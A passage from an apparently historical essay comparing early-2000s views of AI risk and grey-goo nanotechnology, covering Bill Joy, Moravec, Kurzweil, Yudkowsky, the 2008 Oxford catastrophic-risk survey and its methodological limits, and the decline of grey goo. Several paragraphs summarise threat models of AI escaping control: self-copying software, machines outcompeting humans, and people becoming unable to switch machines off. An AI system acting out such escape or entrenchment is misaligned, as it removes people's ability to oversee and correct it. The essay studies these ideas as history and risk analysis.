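Joy thought other people weren't more worried because they were so used to scientific breakthroughs that they accepted new technology without question. In his view, they had missed that with robots, nanotechnology and engineered organisms alike, "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". Self-replication gave AI a path to catastrophe much like that of grey goo. He considered copying within computer networks only a nuisance, because at worst it could disable a machine or take down a network. In 2026, much of the concern about AI involves software that can be copied in this way, and losing a network is no longer a minor harm.

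The essay contained two other paths. Joy quoted Moravec's comparison with South America, where northern mammals displaced nearly all the native marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge formed. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until human beings couldn't afford to live. Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Kurzweil had reprinted. It described people gradually letting machines make their decisions because the machines decide better, until they depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

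By April 2000, therefore, a catalogue writer could have read in a popular magazine about several routes from AI to disaster. None of them requires a machine that hates people. But two are slow social changes with no obvious starting point, which makes them hard to fit into a list of triggers such as an asteroid or a virus. Perhaps writers had less trouble seeing the steps to disaster than fitting them into the way the catalogues described hazards.

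Writers who knew the technology well still disagreed about the danger. Brown and Duguid knew it about as well as Joy did and thought his fear of robots premature. Kurzweil believed in the same future as Joy but expected it to turn out well. Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", while adding that people always accused him of being an optimist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He conceded that nothing could absolutely protect us from a hostile intelligence greater than our own, and hoped that open markets would help, along with spreading human values through the technology as it developed.

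Yudkowsky worried more about AI than Kurzweil did, but he didn't dismiss nanotechnology. In *against "AI risk"*, an online discussion from 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman reported that Yudkowsky often named nanotechnology as the danger he would work on if he knew that AI was impossible. Joy, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky all took both technologies seriously, so their views give little support to the idea that worrying about one speculative hazard kept people from worrying about the other.

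### The 2008 Oxford survey

The best evidence of how a larger group compared the two comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, which also launched Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The medians were:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
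|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median for human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

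AI comes seventh out of eight in the first column and ties for first place in the last. Respondents seem to have thought that superintelligent AI would probably kill hardly anyone, but that if it did kill a billion people, it would probably kill everybody. They rated natural pandemics very likely to kill a million people but very unlikely to cause human extinction. So whether a writer considered AI a minor danger could depend on which column they had in mind. On these figures, someone planning for disasters with a million victims had good reason to start with pandemics and war.

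By 2008 participants had also separated nanotechnology weapons from accidents. They put the chance of extinction from a nanotechnology accident, such as grey goo, at a tenth of the chance of extinction from AI.

These numbers deserve little trust as forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take them with a grain of salt, and didn't state how many people had answered. They left out blank responses, although some may have meant zero, and this could change the medians considerably. If nine people answer a question and four leave it blank, the published median is the fifth-lowest answer, but if the blanks meant zero, it should be the third-lowest of the nine. They also warned of the availability heuristic and of "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability after splitting it into parts. Yudkowsky had lectured at the conference, and people who spend several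 days at a meeting about global catastrophe are unlikely to be typical of scientists.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, added that conference participants influence one another, so a survey of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent opinions. They reviewed 66 sources that quantified existential risks. Every source that covered AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, because nobody had a model or past events to calculate from.

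The survey is much better evidence of what these people believed. Anders Sandberg summed up the discussions a few days later in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). Bioweapons, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligence were among the top concerns. Participants thought the probability of each was low at the time but likely to grow. They agreed with Posner that AI was a problem for later decades, and they treated that as a reason to start work early. Sandberg saw an opportunity to work out safeguards before the dangers arrived.

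### AI as a remedy

Another possible explanation, separate from the five reasons, is that people who believed in powerful AI said little about its dangers because they expected it to remove other dangers. Some of them certainly expected this. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it was desirable to get superintelligence early because it could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences against dangerous nanomachines, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He added that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever they did.

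The argument for hurrying depends on how much hurrying costs. Suppose other hazards carry a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year until superintelligence arrives and ends them, and that carefully built superintelligence carries a 5 per cent risk of its own. Taking twenty years longer to build it carefully leaves a chance of survival of

0.998²⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 91.3 per cent.

Building it immediately is better only if the rushed version carries a risk below about 8.7 per cent. If rushing doubles the risk to 10 per cent, waiting is better, even though the other hazards continue in the meantime. These figures are not Bostrom's, and a reader could easily choose others that favour speed.

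The hope of a remedy doesn't explain the neglect, for two reasons. First, it doesn't fit the writers who said least. In the passages that reviewers quoted, Posner imagined robots as conquerors, not rescuers, and Rees's 2003 article mentioned neither possibility. Second, people had the same kind of hope for nanotechnology. The Foresight guidelines promised new medicines and material abundance, and suggested that abundance could make the world more secure by reducing conflict over resources, but they are also full of safety rules.

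People who expected AI to help often worried about it too. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Oxford participants for policy recommendations, some advised against funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others recommended crash programmes, partly to understand the risks and partly to use the technologies against other catastrophes. Expecting AI to help may have affected how fast people wanted to build it, but there is little sign that it stopped them from discussing the danger.

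### What became of grey goo

Grey goo began to lose support while the catalogues were still coming out. In his 2003 review of Rees, Park put the threat at zero. He pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they haven't covered the Earth because they run out of food and can't make copies of themselves out of just any material. The objection is sensible, but it assumes that engineers could not design something with a broader diet than bacteria have, and Drexler feared that they could.

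Drexler himself changed the argument in 2004. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted people from more serious issues, such as strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that systems that don't copy themselves would manufacture things with molecular precision more simply and efficiently. That October the Foresight Institute revised its guidelines to match. The machines would work like the conveyor belts and assembly robots in a factory, and one removed from the system would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

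This made an accident much less likely, because manufacturers would have no reason to build the dangerous machine. Somebody might still build one as a weapon, the possibility that Bostrom had ranked first and the Oxford participants had placed level with AI. Shulman later looked into that too. After reading decades of work by the Foresight Institute and a similar group, he wrote in the 2012 discussion that he was "not very impressed" by the risk of extinction. The main danger he could see was weapons that hunted down the survivors of an all-out war. The detail that had made nanotechnology easier to write about also made the danger easier to check, and Shulman came to think it was smaller.

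As of December 2026, nobody has built a free-living machine of the kind Drexler described in 1986. Companies sell many products that contain nanoparticles or very fine coatings, but research on molecular manufacturing has almost stopped. This doesn't prove that grey goo is impossible, and Leslie's estimate of two or three centuries leaves plenty of time. Still, declining to worry about it around 2000 has done no harm so far, and skepticism about speculative hazards was at least partly justified.

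The same caution would have led them to ignore AI, which was just as speculative and just as popular with novelists. AI and nanotechnology looked much more alike in 2000 than they did twenty years later. Engineers working on precise manufacturing found that they got a better design by leaving out the dangerous feature, a machine's ability to copy itself in the wild. Customers of AI companies, by contrast, want systems that can handle many kinds of task and carry out long plans without supervision, which are the abilities that worried Yudkowsky.
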